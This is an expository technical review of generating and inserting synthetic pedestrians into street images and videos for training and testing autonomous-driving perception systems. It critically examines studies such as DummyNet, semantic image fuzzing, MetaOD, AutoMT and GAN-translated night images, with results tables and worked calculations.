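Vobecký, Hurych and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation*, gave the user control over pose, appearance and background. They named their GAN DummyNet after the dolls that carmakers use to test emergency braking. It takes three inputs:

- The pose consists of up to 17 keypoints, such as the shoulders, knees and ankles. A statistical model of real poses can supply new ones.
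- The appearance is a code of 16 numbers that describes clothing, hair and so on. An encoder extracts it from a small picture of a person.
- The background is a real street image.

A separate network, the mask estimator, predicts from the keypoints which pixels the body will cover. Its output M has a value from 0 to 1 for every pixel. DummyNet uses it to combine the generated image with the background:

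final image = M × generated image + (1 − M) × background

The formula applies to each pixel separately. M is close to 1 in the middle of the body, where the generated person hides the street, and 0 away from the body, where the street stays as it was. If M is 0.7 at the edge of a sleeve, the generated brightness is 50 and the background brightness is 150, then the final brightness is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 150 = 80, which gives a soft edge. Because M is 0 on the road beside a person's feet, DummyNet can't darken the road there, so its people cast no shadows.

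To train DummyNet, Vobecký and colleagues used frames from YouTube videos in which a pose-estimation program had found people. For each frame, the program removes the person and gives the generator that person's pose, appearance code and surroundings. The generator has to paint the person back in. Its loss has four parts, each with its own weight:

L = λ₁ L_adversarial + λ₂ L_discriminator features + λ₃ L_VGG features + λ₄ L_appearance

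1. The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator can tell the combined image from a real one.
2. The discriminator-feature loss compares the real and the repainted person using features that the discriminator computes.
3. The VGG-feature loss does the same with features from VGG19, an object-recognition network.
4. The appearance loss encodes the repainted person and measures how far the new code is from the one the generator received:

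L_appearance = ‖ENC(M × input image) − ENC(M × generated image)‖₁

ENC is the encoder, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes. Without this term, the generator could ignore the code and produce pedestrians who all wear similar clothes. The mask limits the comparison to the person's pixels.

When adding people to Cityscapes images, the program places them on the road, the pavement or other ground, near someone already in the image if possible. It sets their height with a linear formula, h = a·y + b, where y is the height of the feet above the bottom of the image, and a and b are fitted to the training data. The formula assumes a flat road and a pedestrian of average height, so it would draw a child at adult size and gives the wrong height on a steep hill.

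### DummyNet's results by day and night

Vobecký and colleagues added DummyNet's people to the training images of two detectors and compared the results with those from other sources of people. The daytime test used CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for Cityscapes, and the night test used NightOwls, a set of night-time street images. The training data for the night test included labelled daytime images and generated people on empty night streets, but no real pictures of people at night. The table gives the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of false-detection rates, so lower is better.

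| People added to the training images | CityPersons, day | NightOwls, night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.44% | 41.90% |
| ADGAN, a GAN designed for changing people's poses and clothes | 10.85% | 36.60% |
| SURREAL, computer-rendered people | 11.38% | 32.94% |
| Cut, Paste and Learn, pasted cut-outs | 11.36% | 30.73% |
| Human3.6M, photographs of people in many poses but few outfits | 10.59% | 27.83% |
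| DummyNet | 10.25% | 24.95% |

The daytime improvement is small, with DummyNet leading the pasted Human3.6M photographs by only 0.34 points. The detector's original developers reported a miss rate of 11.02%, and Vobecký and colleagues got 11.44% when they repeated the training. They attribute this difference of 0.42 points, which is larger than DummyNet's lead, to random starting weights. DummyNet probably helped, but the daytime figures aren't enough to show that it works better than pasted photographs.

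The improvement at night is much larger, at 17 points. Simple pasting achieved about two thirds of that gain, lowering the miss rate to 30.73%. Part of the benefit may come from the night streets rather than the added people, because the detector trained without added people had no night streets in its training data. Vobecký and colleagues did not test the effect of adding the empty night streets alone, although Ouyang and colleagues had run that test with their own empty streets.

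In a test with a smaller network, training on 10,000 generated people and no real ones worked better than training on 100 real people but worse than training on 1,000. The network only had to detect whether a crop from a night image contained a person. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 71% of people after training on the generated people. With no generated people, it missed 88% after training on 100 real people and 64% after training on 1,000.

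In a daytime experiment, Vobecký and colleagues added different numbers of generated people to a set of 100 real ones and found that adding more did not always help.

| Generated people added | Miss rate at 1% false positives | Miss rate at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 68.2% |
| 75 | 76.3% | 42.5% |
| 200 | 83.6% | 49.0% |
| 500 | 86.1% | 63.6% |
| 1,000 | 79.0% | 46.3% |

They attribute the decline after 75 to a gap between real and synthetic images. That can't be the whole explanation, since 1,000 generated people gave better results than 500, so chance probably played a part. The best number was close to the number of real examples, as with the imposters, but this isn't a general rule. In the night-time version with 100 real people, 20,000 generated people gave about the same miss rate as 5,000.

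### Variety before photorealism

Vobecký and colleagues write that they aimed to cover many poses, clothes and backgrounds rather than to produce photorealistic people. They cite a dataset of computer-generated chairs pasted onto random photographs. Other researchers had used it successfully to train networks that estimate movement. The networks learned how edges shift between frames even though the images were unrealistic.

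They tested this priority by removing parts of DummyNet and measuring how the miss rate changed for the small night-time network, which was trained without any real people. The miss rates are at 1% false positives.

| Version of DummyNet | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 70.6% |
| Clothing from any photograph, not only dark ones | 74.0% |
| Crude outline drawn around the keypoints instead of the estimated mask | 77.0% |
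| Same appearance for everyone | 87.5% |
| Everyone generated for one background, then pasted onto others | 87.7% |
| Same pose for everyone | 89.1% |

A crude outline did much less harm than a single pose or a single appearance, which supports the preference for variety. But some kinds of realism also matter for training, since fitting each person to the background mattered almost as much as varying the pose. The network learned far less from people generated for one street and pasted into others, where the lighting presumably didn't match.

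### Why a good training image can be a bad test

These detector results all concern training, which Vobecký and colleagues present as a first step. Their later aim is validation, in which generated people would complement the dolls used on test tracks. The dolls have unrealistic clothes, poses and movements, but a real camera films them at a known distance, with real shadows. Generated people can take any pose and wear any clothes, but each physical detail may be wrong.

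Faulty images matter less in training than in testing because each one changes the network's weights only slightly, and developers can then check on real photographs whether the whole set helped. In a test, each image produces a result that counts for or against the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester inserts 1,000 people and the generator leaves 30 of them unrecognisable. The detector misses those 30 and 40 of the other 970. Its measured miss rate is 7.0%, but its miss rate on the valid images is 4.1%, and 43% of the apparent failures are due to faulty images. In a training set, the same 30 images would make up 3% of the examples and might do no noticeable harm.

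GANs tend to produce images that no longer match their labels. In *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025) placed 3D models of pedestrians in Cityscapes images and used a CycleGAN generator to make them look real. The discriminator easily recognised the artificial people, so the generator learned to paint them out, while the labels still marked them as present.

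Savkin and colleagues used separate discriminators for people and for everything else to keep the generator from replacing people with empty road. The person discriminator sees only the pixels labeled as a person and compares them with real people, so it can reject a patch of road where a person should be. About 95% of the pixels belong to the background, so they also reduced the weight of the background discriminator. Training with the finished images raised a detector's average precision for people from 33.0% to 35.6%. That average doesn't show whether a few people still vanished, which a tester would need to know.

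Generated people can also be too easy to detect. Ouyang and colleagues trained a detector on 300 real Cityscapes images and ran it on 500 PS-GAN samples, where its average precision was 90.1%. A detector trained on the same number of real images scored 47.1% on real streets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because PS-GAN avoids the small and partly hidden people who make detection difficult on real streets. Ouyang and colleagues took the 90.1% as a sign of image quality, but testers should treat it as a warning, because a detector could pass a test on such images and still miss half the people on a real road.

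The same detector scored only 58.8% on people generated by Pix2Pix, so a tester who had used Pix2Pix would have recorded many more failures. The score on generated people therefore depends on both the generator and the detector.

Huang and Ramanan offer some evidence that generated images can be used to test detectors. They ran several detectors on the imposters and on the real Precarious Pedestrians, and the detectors ranked in the same order on both. A generated test could therefore be good enough to choose between two detectors even if the miss rates it gives are wrong. However, their own detector came first on both sets, and it had an advantage on the generated set because it was the only one trained on imposters. The ranking of the other detectors is more informative, but they were all trained on the same set of ordinary street scenes.

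Stronger evidence would come from comparing a detector's results on matched real and artificial people. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, did this for people in the dark. They darkened real photographs instead of inserting anyone:

1. They paired a well-lit person with a real person in the dark who filled a similar area of the image.
2. They darkened the first photograph until both people were equally dark, and adjusted the noise to match what the camera's sensor would record.
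3. They ran a detector on 500 real dark people and on the 500 artificially dark ones, and repeated this with two more groups.

The real and artificial scores agreed within the margin of error for most measures, including mAP. When Pais and colleagues darkened the pixels without adjusting the noise, the mAP scores no longer agreed. The scores also differed when the detector's box had to match the label very closely, perhaps because annotators draw less accurate boxes in the dark.

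The same check would work for inserted people. For one visual comparison, Ouyang and colleagues covered real pedestrians with noise and generated new people in the same places, which gives almost ideal pairs. They published the comparison but no detector scores for the real and generated person in each pair. If a detector missed 20% of both the generated people and the originals, the generator would be about right on average. Matching averages would still not validate an individual failure, because the detector could be missing different people for different reasons.

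### Insertion with diffusion and video models

In recent systems, a 3D model of the road user sets the shape, position and size, and a diffusion model then makes the result look real. *R3D2* (2025) needs only one diffusion step, which makes it fast enough for a simulator. It is trained on reconstructions of real scenes in which a 3D model replaces a real object. It learns to turn the edited view back into the original, which means adding the shadows and lighting that PS-GAN and DummyNet leave out. *DriveWeaver* (2026) inserts vehicles into driving video, and the result can be converted into a 3D scene that a simulator can render from other positions.

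Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, insert 3D models, including pedestrians, into video from a car's six cameras. Their system, Dream4Drive, gives a video model five images for each frame. Three show the background's depth, its edges and the direction its surfaces face, and the other two show the new object and its outline. The video model then produces the finished scene, consistent across the cameras.

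Zeng and colleagues also question earlier claims about training with generated data. In previous studies, a detector typically trained on generated images first and then on real ones, so it trained for twice as long as the detector it was compared with. When they trained a detector for twice as long on real images alone, mAP reached 38.4%, while the five earlier methods they list scored between 35.4% and 38.1%. The criticism may also apply to the imposters, whose best result included an extra round of training.

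Dream4Drive did better with only 420 inserted samples added to 28,130 real ones.

| Training time | Real images only | With 3D models pasted in | With Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Double | 42.2% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| Triple | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

The figures are mAP over all classes, and most of the gain at normal training time came from large vehicles such as buses and lorries, so they are weak evidence of any gain for pedestrians. Pasting objects without shadows or reflections gave most of the benefit at normal training time but none when training time was tripled.

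Objects inserted far away improved the detector more than close ones did. Zeng and colleagues think the close objects blocked the view of other objects. But a person close to the car is one of the most important cases for testing emergency braking, even if that image would add little to training.

General image editors can now insert road users from a written instruction, but not reliably. For TrafficImag, Li and colleagues tested four editors on 30 removals and 30 insertions in images from fixed roadside cameras, with two attempts at each. The table shows successes out of 60 attempts.

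| Image editor | Insertions completed | Insertions with correct geometry | Removals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 46 | 50 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 43 | 47 | 51 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 41 | 44 | 49 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 35 | 39 | 45 |

An inserted object has correct geometry when its location, heading, scale, perspective and contact with the road all suit the lane. Even the best editor failed at almost a quarter of the insertions, so a tester would have to check every image. The examples Li and colleagues show are vehicles. Pedestrians could be easier to insert because their heading matters less, or harder because they are smaller and have more complicated outlines.

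Some of this work still involves GANs. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) uses the GAN StyleGAN2 to vary the surface textures of 3D pedestrians in simulated validation scenes. The simulator handles position, scale and occlusion, so the GAN can't misplace or erase anyone. An automatic filter checks for faulty textures, such as those with a colour tint or uneven brightness.

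However, the textures were more realistic than varied. By a standard measure, about 64% of the generated textures resembled real ones, but only 3% to 5% of the real textures resembled any generated one. Tests using these pedestrians would therefore leave out most real clothing.

### Whether generated people move like people

A still image is enough to test a detector on one frame, but testing whether a car predicts that someone will step into the road requires a moving person. In *PEDRA*, Appelle and Lynch (2025) measured how pedestrians move in videos from five openly available models: Wan2.1, CogVideoX1.5, HunyuanVideo, LTX-Video and Open-Sora 2.0. For one part of the study, each model made 900 five-second videos from written descriptions of public places. Appelle and Lynch followed the people with a tracking program and used a reconstruction of the scene to convert their positions into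 metres.

People in the generated videos moved at an average of 0.38 to 0.80 metres per second, depending on the model, compared with 0.91 in real footage. These averages include people standing still. Between 2.7% and 9.9% of the generated people were within 10 centimetres of another person at any moment, compared with 1.2% in real footage. The generated scenes contained more people, which explains part of this difference. In videos generated from descriptions of sparse scenes, the share was 1.7%.

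Some faults were more basic, with people merging, vanishing in the middle of the picture or walking through one another. Appelle and Lynch found these faults most often in people who filled few pixels. That is a serious limitation for driving tests, because a car has to react to pedestrians while they are still far away and look small. If a distant person vanishes halfway across the road, a detector is right to stop reporting them, but it will be marked wrong if the test still lists a person there.

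The cameras in the study were meant to stay still, so the study doesn't show how well the models handle the view from a moving car. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still lose track of road users. In July 2026, Li and colleagues used three commercial video models to continue edited roadside scenes for eight seconds. The best, Seedance 2.0, met all their requirements in 55% of its videos and kept the controlled road user recognisable in 83%. When they replaced the edited first frame with one that had been checked, the success rate rose to 67%, so some of the failures had begun with a faulty insertion.

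Another approach is to generate the movement before the picture. Spooner, Palade and colleagues (2021), in *Generation of Pedestrian Crossing Scenarios Using Ped-Cross Generative Adversarial Network*, trained a GAN on the poses of pedestrians filmed from cars. They labelled each sequence by hand with the direction of movement and behaviour such as hesitating, freezing or tripping. Their GAN produces a moving skeleton of keypoints, which a tester can check for impossible steps before adding a person to a street image. DummyNet also takes 17 keypoints as input, so in principle it could turn each pose into a picture of a person. But it generates each frame separately, so the person's clothes and outline might flicker even if the appearance code stays the same.

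## Inserted pedestrians as test cases

Testing with inserted people requires a reliable expected answer for every image, unlike the training experiments with PS-GAN and DummyNet. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, obtained these answers by copying real people, along with their labels, from one street photograph into another. Their method makes its images without a GAN or any other generative model, but it is still a useful guide to testing with generated pedestrians because they ran it on a large scale and checked the apparent failures by hand.

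### Editing an image and its labels together

In software testing, fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs. Woodlief and colleagues apply this to road scenes, starting with a photograph from Cityscapes and its pixel-by-pixel label map. Their program makes the same change to both, so if it pastes a person over part of a road, it also relabels those pixels from "road" to "person". The edited map is the expected answer for the test. The program adds a person in about 0.6 seconds, whereas a human annotator needs more than 90 minutes on average to label such an image from scratch.

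They wanted each test image to be new, have known labels and be one that a real camera could have taken. In their view, no generative method of the time met all three requirements. Inpainting, in which a network fills a gap in an image, leaves the labels uncertain because nobody specifies what the filled area will show, and the results get worse as the gap grows. Their prototype, which removed a car from a photograph, left visible distortions and odd lighting where the car had been. Direct synthesis, which draws a street from a label map as pix2pixHD does, starts from known labels. But they found that it leaves some regions unconstrained and fills them by inpainting, with the same faults.

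Pasting in a pedestrian from a real photo avoids both problems inside the person's outline, because those pixels come from a real camera and annotators have already labelled them. The whole picture can still be invalid if the person doesn't fit the new street.

### One pedestrian through the checks

Take a man who is crossing the road in one Cityscapes photograph. To add him to another, the program works as follows:

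1. It checks that nothing hides part of him and that the longer side of his bounding box is at least 50 pixels.
2. It estimates the vanishing point of each photograph, where parallel lines such as kerbs seem to meet, and checks that both points lie in the same quarter of the image.
3. It checks that the lower left corner of his box would fall on the road in the new image.
4. It compares the median brightness of his pixels with that of the pixels he would cover. The two must be within 5 units on a scale of 0 to 255.
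5. It pastes him at the same pixel coordinates as before and labels those pixels "person" in the new map.

If he fails a check, the program tries someone else.

Keeping his size and position is correct only if both cameras point at the road at the same angle, and a quarter of the image is a loose match. Suppose the horizon is 400 pixels from the top of the first photograph and 460 from the top of the second, because the second car has tilted back slightly. The man's feet, 550 pixels from the top, are 150 pixels below the first horizon but only 90 below the second. If the camera is 1.25 metres above the road, a man 1.75 metres tall is 210 pixels high in the first photograph. At the same size in the second, he looks 2.9 metres tall. A stricter match would prevent this but leave fewer pairs of photographs to combine.

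The brightness check should prevent people taken from sunlit streets from being inserted into shaded ones, but a person's brightness depends on clothes as well as light. A man in a black coat would fail the check against pale tarmac even if the light matched. The check also tends to pass people who are about as bright as their background, which probably makes them harder to detect and so more useful as tests.

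The program doesn't draw shadows because it would need the positions of the light source and every object in the scene, and the Cityscapes labels don't provide them. On a sunny street, an inserted pedestrian would have no shadow while the parked cars nearby did. Woodlief and colleagues acknowledge that this can make an image invalid. The program also ignores depth, so it can paste a distant object over a nearer one. In one of their examples, a car covers someone walking a dog. They chose to allow some overlap because partly hidden objects make interesting tests.

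### 280 inconsistencies in 250,000 runs

Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 test images, divided equally between added people, added cars and recoloured cars. They ran every image through the five highest-ranked segmentation models on the Cityscapes benchmark that had public code and trained weights. They scored each model by the percentage of pixels it labelled correctly, and counted an inconsistency if the edit lowered the score by at least 1 percentage point.

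| Edit | Inconsistencies | Share of 250,000 model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Added car | 877 | 0.35% |
| Added person | 280 | 0.11% |
| Recoloured car | 53 | 0.02% |

The three edits together caused 1,210 inconsistencies. The 0.11% for added people is not a miss rate, because the score covers the whole image. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so the 1-point drop needed for an inconsistency means about 21,000 more wrong pixels. A person in a box 50 pixels high and 20 wide covers at most 1,000 pixels, so a model could miss that person completely and lose only 0.05 points. If a person's outline fills 60% of a box that is 0.4 times as wide as it is high, the person would have to be about 300 pixels high, nearly 30% of the image's height, for a complete miss to cause an inconsistency by itself.

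Some of the 280 inconsistencies therefore have little to do with finding people. In one example, the added person stands in front of a bus, and the model EfficientPS then labels the bus as a train, which lowers the model's score by 1.37 points. To measure whether a model finds people, a tester could score only the inserted person's pixels, which the edited map already identifies.

The choice of photographs may also have kept the rate low. Woodlief and colleagues started with 3,475 labelled images, the same number as the Cityscapes training set (2,975) and validation set (500) combined. If those were the images they used, the models had probably trained on most of these streets and people. They then removed 42 images on which the top-ranked model scored below 95%, so that already difficult images would not obscure the effect of the edit.

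EfficientPS and Nvidia's SemSeg had the highest benchmark scores but also the most inconsistencies under these edits, with 477 and 211 respectively, though these counts include false alarms.

### False alarms among the largest drops

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan each inspected every image that lowered a model's score by 5 points or more, and a 10% sample of those with smaller drops. If any of the three judged an image invalid, they counted it as a false alarm. The table shows the share of false alarms by the size of the drop.

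| Model | 1 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | no cases |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | no cases |

For four of the five models, false alarms made up 47% to 75% of the drops between 5 and 10 points. Their share of smaller drops was lower in these models, probably because badly broken images confuse a model most. The figures for drops above 10 points are less certain because the whole study had only 20 of them.

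Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers could use the size of the drop to decide which failures to examine first. For most of these models, developers would then start with the least reliable tests. But judging an image takes only a few seconds, so a developer can still sort through a few hundred by hand.

The study doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate for added people. If the 11% to 43% range for small drops applied to them, about 30 to 120 of the 280 inconsistencies would be false alarms. The 250,000 runs must also include many invalid images that the models handled without a large drop, and nobody checked those.

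### Why a discriminator did not remove the invalid images

Woodlief and colleagues trained a discriminator to filter out invalid images automatically, using more than 48,000 images from Cityscapes and their own program. It learned to tell edited images from originals but could not tell valid edited images from invalid ones.

The training labels help to explain this result. They marked every edited image as generated, whether or not it was valid, so the network was not trained to tell valid edits from invalid ones. A hard edge around a pasted person would have been enough to identify an edited image. Woodlief and colleagues suspect that the network needed much more training data, but more images with the same two labels might only have made it better at detecting pasted edges.

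The alternative was to sort about 24,000 edited images into valid and invalid by hand, which they considered too much work. At five seconds per image, this would take one person about 33 hours. Sorting a smaller set might have been enough to show whether the idea works.

The discriminator in a GAN also learns from only two labels, real and generated, so a tester can't assume it will filter out invalid images. After successful training, it can't tell even real and generated images apart. If it can still recognise generated images, it may reject a valid one for a slight blur and accept a sharp picture of a man 2.9 metres tall. Huang and Ramanan's discriminator had an easier task because it only selected scenes for training.

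In *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios*, Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried a filter with a narrower task. They used a diffusion model to add pedestrians to Cityscapes scenes, controlling each figure with a text prompt and a pose. The filter checks whether the figure has the requested attributes using CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. They report that the figures matched their descriptions about 25% better, but a figure can match its description and still be the wrong size for the street. They then ran segmentation models on the images but assessed the results only by eye.

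### MetaOD and the objects already in the picture

An object detector may miss a pasted object simply because it blends badly with the background. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, avoid this problem by ignoring the inserted object when they score the detector. Their program, MetaOD, checks whether the detector still finds everything else. It chooses and places the object by these rules:

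- The object belongs to a class already present in the photograph and resembles the existing examples.
- The program resizes it to the average size of those examples, but doesn't rotate or blur it.
- It must not overlap any existing object.
- It goes close to an existing object. In a trial with 50 photographs, this produced 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions.

If inserting an object causes an error, MetaOD moves that object towards the centre of the existing objects to look for other positions that cause errors.

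MetaOD uses the detector's own output on the original photograph as the expected answer. It reports a failure unless the remaining detections match that output with an mAP of 100%, so losing a single object counts as a failure. Wang and Su tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with four public models. Of 292,206 images, 38,345 (13.1%) caused failures. In one street scene, a detector no longer found a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD inserted another vehicle.

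The difference between 13.1% and the 0.11% for added people is only weak evidence of which models are worse. MetaOD searches for positions that cause errors and counts any lost object, while Woodlief and colleagues placed people without such a search and required a drop of 1 point over the whole image. MetaOD's main test also used everyday photographs with objects from 79 classes, so its result isn't specific to pedestrians.

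Wang and Su don't report a false-alarm rate. They resubmitted about 800 of the failing images to the detectors and looked at the outputs, but did not say how many of the images were valid. Their measure of naturalness compares the edges in each edited image with those in its own background. The scores were above 98%, which is unsurprising because most of the picture is unchanged. The expected answer can also be wrong. If the detector mistakes a post for a person in the original photograph but not in the edited one, MetaOD records a failure.

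The placement rules don't account for distance or the ground either. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *MultiTest* that such a method can leave a car hanging in the air. Their own tool inserts 3D models of objects such as cars into camera images and matching laser scans. It uses the scans to find the road surface, rule out collisions and work out which objects hide others. Savkin and colleagues apply similar rules to 3D pedestrians, placing them on roads or pavements, clear of cars, trees and poles. They also match the virtual camera to the real one, so perspective doesn't depend on a rough estimate of the vanishing point.

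Wang and Su's retraining experiment illustrates why the labels should change with the image. They took a detector trained on 900 street photographs and continued its training in three ways, then tested it on 100 other photographs.

| Images used for further training | mAP |
|---|---|
| The same 900 photographs | 9.3% |
| The photographs and 900 edited images that had caused failures | 10.5% |
| The photographs and 900 edited images not selected for failures | 8.6% |

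Wang and Su present the rise to 10.5% as a benefit of training on failures. But they gave each edited image the labels of its original background, so the inserted object had no label and training would have penalised the detector for finding it. This penalty may have contributed to the fall to 8.6%, which they suggest was due to overfitting. With only 100 test photographs, chance may explain part of both changes.

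They also considered making the images with a GAN, but decided against it because a GAN's output can't be guaranteed, it often blurs objects when blending them, and it is difficult to train for arbitrary scenes.

### Generated pedestrians and the decision to slow down

More recent tests do insert generated people. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn German and Californian traffic rules into tests. A typical test adds a pedestrian to the road and checks whether the car slows down. The diffusion model FLUX.1-Fill paints the pedestrian into one frame of real footage, and the video model VISTA produces a short sequence from the edited frame. Other tests add vehicles, signs or traffic lights, or change the weather.

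Liang and colleagues trained six driving models to predict speed and steering from camera images. If a test requires slowing down, the predicted speed must fall below a limit that depends on how much the six models' predictions vary. The predictions broke the rule being checked in 9% to 28% of tests, depending on the model and the country. The study gives no separate rate for pedestrians.

Only 41% of AutoMT's tests in Germany and 48% in California passed its automatic validity checks. Most of the rest failed because the requested change wasn't properly visible in the image. Woodlief and colleagues had rejected inpainting because of uncertainty about labels, so that problem remained three years later with a much better generator. Song and colleagues likewise found that unrealistic or inaccurate output was a limitation of nearly all the types of generative model they surveyed.

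Fifteen licensed drivers then judged 118 of the tests that had passed, rating the videos' realism at an average of 3.61 out of 5. In one video, FLUX.1-Fill had removed trees to make room for a group of pedestrians. The drivers also judged whether each model's predicted speed or steering was reasonable, and the table compares their verdicts with AutoMT's.

| | Drivers saw a fault | Drivers saw no fault |
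|---|---|---|
| AutoMT reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| AutoMT reported no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Liang and colleagues call the 14.8% the false-positive rate, but it is a share of all the tests. The drivers disagreed with about a third of the violations that AutoMT reported (14.8 out of 44.1). Some of these disagreements were about the expected answer, not the image. In one case, a model kept its speed after AutoMT added snow, and the drivers considered that safe.

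A change in predicted speed could also come from blur introduced by VISTA, the video model, rather than from the pedestrian alone, because the original footage is real but VISTA generates the whole edited sequence. Running VISTA on an unedited frame would show the effect of the video generation alone. VISTA also uses the car's recorded speed, so the new video may show the car carrying on as before. Two of the six models use several frames at once and could infer from this movement that the car isn't slowing down.

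### Comparisons with real people and objects

None of these studies contains a confirmed failure on real pedestrians. The drivers in the AutoMT study judged generated videos, and Woodlief and colleagues judged edited photographs.

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, used vid2vid, a GAN that generates video from label maps, to redraw Cityscapes scenes from their labels. Each generated person therefore had a real counterpart with the same outline in the same place. The researchers then compared a segmentation model's scores on the real and generated versions of each image. For people, the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.7, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

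A correlation of 0.7 is encouraging for tests that look for difficult scenes, but part of it may come from factors such as size. A distant person covers few pixels and is hard to label in both the real and generated versions, even if vid2vid draws people badly. Rosenzweig and colleagues also trained a second program that used only the segmentation model's output to predict whether the input was real or generated. It was usually right, and was even more accurate when given only the model's errors. The model can therefore score badly on both versions of a scene while making different mistakes in each.

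*Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a similar control for a diffusion model. The experiment replaced real objects with generated versions of themselves and ran an existing detector on the result. Detection got slightly worse, which roughly indicates how much error the generator adds. The experiment covered objects in general, so a tester would have to repeat it for pedestrians.

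*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* compares generated obstacles with real ones in 179 street scenes. A diffusion model replaced the real obstacle in each scene with about 20 different objects, and the experimenters discarded failed images by hand. When prompted with the word "object", Grounding DINO missed 14% of the real obstacles and 16% of the generated ones. Detectors also tended to miss the real obstacle in scenes where they missed many generated ones, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61 depending on the generator's settings.

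In further tests, an object's position on the road affected detection more than its type did. Grounding DINO repeatedly missed inserted objects in certain parts of the scene, even when all of them were robots. The experimenters plan to photograph real objects in those places, which would show whether the detector misses them there too.

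## Whether failures on generated night images match failures on real ones

Tests on day images turned into night, like tests with inserted pedestrians, need to be compared with tests on real images. For *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems* (2021), Xu, Souly and Brahma of Volkswagen's innovation centre in California ran an object detector on real and generated night images. The detector's overall scores on the two sets were almost equal, but it had trouble with different kinds of vehicle in each.

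### One detector and two sets of night images

Xu and colleagues recorded about eight hours of driving on Californian highways and labelled 3,959 frames from the front camera. They wanted to study rare conditions, but fog, rain and accidents appeared too seldom for any statistics, so they used night as the rare condition, with 299 labelled frames.

Xu and colleagues generated further night images with CycleGAN. According to their supplement, the first version, trained only on their own footage, produced blurry pictures with inaccurate colours. They then took a network already trained on other day and night streets and trained it further on 1,800 pairs of day and night images, using small crops instead of shrunken frames to keep fine detail. They picked the final version by eye, which doesn't guarantee that a detector would respond to its images as it does to real ones.

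The model under test was the object detector YOLOv5. It was trained on 3,511 daytime images and no night images, so it was likely to make many errors in the dark. The test sets were 149 real night images and 149 night images generated from the daytime test images. The table gives the average precision for each of the three classes and their mean (mAP), with standard deviations over repeated training runs.

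| Class | Objects, real night | Objects, generated night | Score, real night | Score, generated night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 996 | 0.189 ± 0.033 | 0.392 ± 0.052 |
| Large vehicles | 227 | 180 | 0.132 ± 0.040 | 0.051 ± 0.010 |
| Motorbikes | 12 | 21 | 0.294 ± 0.058 | 0.119 ± 0.038 |
| All | 2,294 | 1,197 | 0.205 ± 0.021 | 0.188 ± 0.026 |

### How the class differences cancel

A tester who saw only the bottom row might conclude that generated night images are a good substitute for real ones, since the two scores differ by just 0.017. But on the generated images, the score for cars was 0.203 higher, while the scores for large vehicles and motorbikes were 0.081 and 0.175 lower. The average of the three differences is

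(0.203 − 0.081 − 0.175) / 3 = −0.018

which is the overall gap, apart from rounding. If the signs are ignored, the average difference is 0.153, about nine times as large.

The agreement also depends on very few objects. Because mAP gives every class equal weight, the 12 real motorbikes count as much as the 2,055 real cars. Without motorbikes, the averages would be 0.16 on real images and 0.22 on generated ones, so the generated images would look easier instead of slightly harder. If classes were weighted by their number of objects, the averages would be 0.18 and 0.34.

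A developer who had only the generated images would think the detector was about twice as good at finding cars in the dark as it was on the real images, which could affect what they decide to fix.

### Different traffic and different labels

Xu and colleagues attribute the class differences to the objects in the two sets. The generated images have the same traffic as the daytime scenes, about 7 cars per image, while the real night images have about 14. Dense traffic contains more distant and partly hidden cars, which could explain why cars scored lower on the real images. But large vehicles and motorbikes scored higher on the real images, so the real scenes can't have been harder for every class.

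The generator may have contributed too. The generated images show the same vehicles as the daytime images they were made from, so traffic doesn't differ between the two sets. On the daytime images, a detector trained on both day and generated night images scored 0.865 for cars and 0.605 for large vehicles. Xu and colleagues report that adding generated images to the training set barely changed daytime performance, so the detector trained only on daytime images probably scored about the same. If so, translation into night cut its score for cars by about 55% and its score for large vehicles by about 92%. Real darkness may also affect large vehicles more than cars, or CycleGAN may have made large vehicles too dark, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

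The labels are another possible cause. Annotators can label only what is visible in a real night image, but a generated one keeps its daytime labels, so the detector may be penalized for missing a truck that the translation has completely hidden.

The motorbike scores are especially uncertain. There are only 12 motorbikes, so detecting one more raises recall by 8 percentage points. The standard deviations include variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test images.

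### The lower half of a truck

Xu and colleagues found one similar error in real and generated night images. In the example they show of each, the detector mistakes the lower half of a truck for cars. They suggest that the test car's headlights light only the lower part of a tall vehicle, which confuses a detector trained on fully visible trucks.

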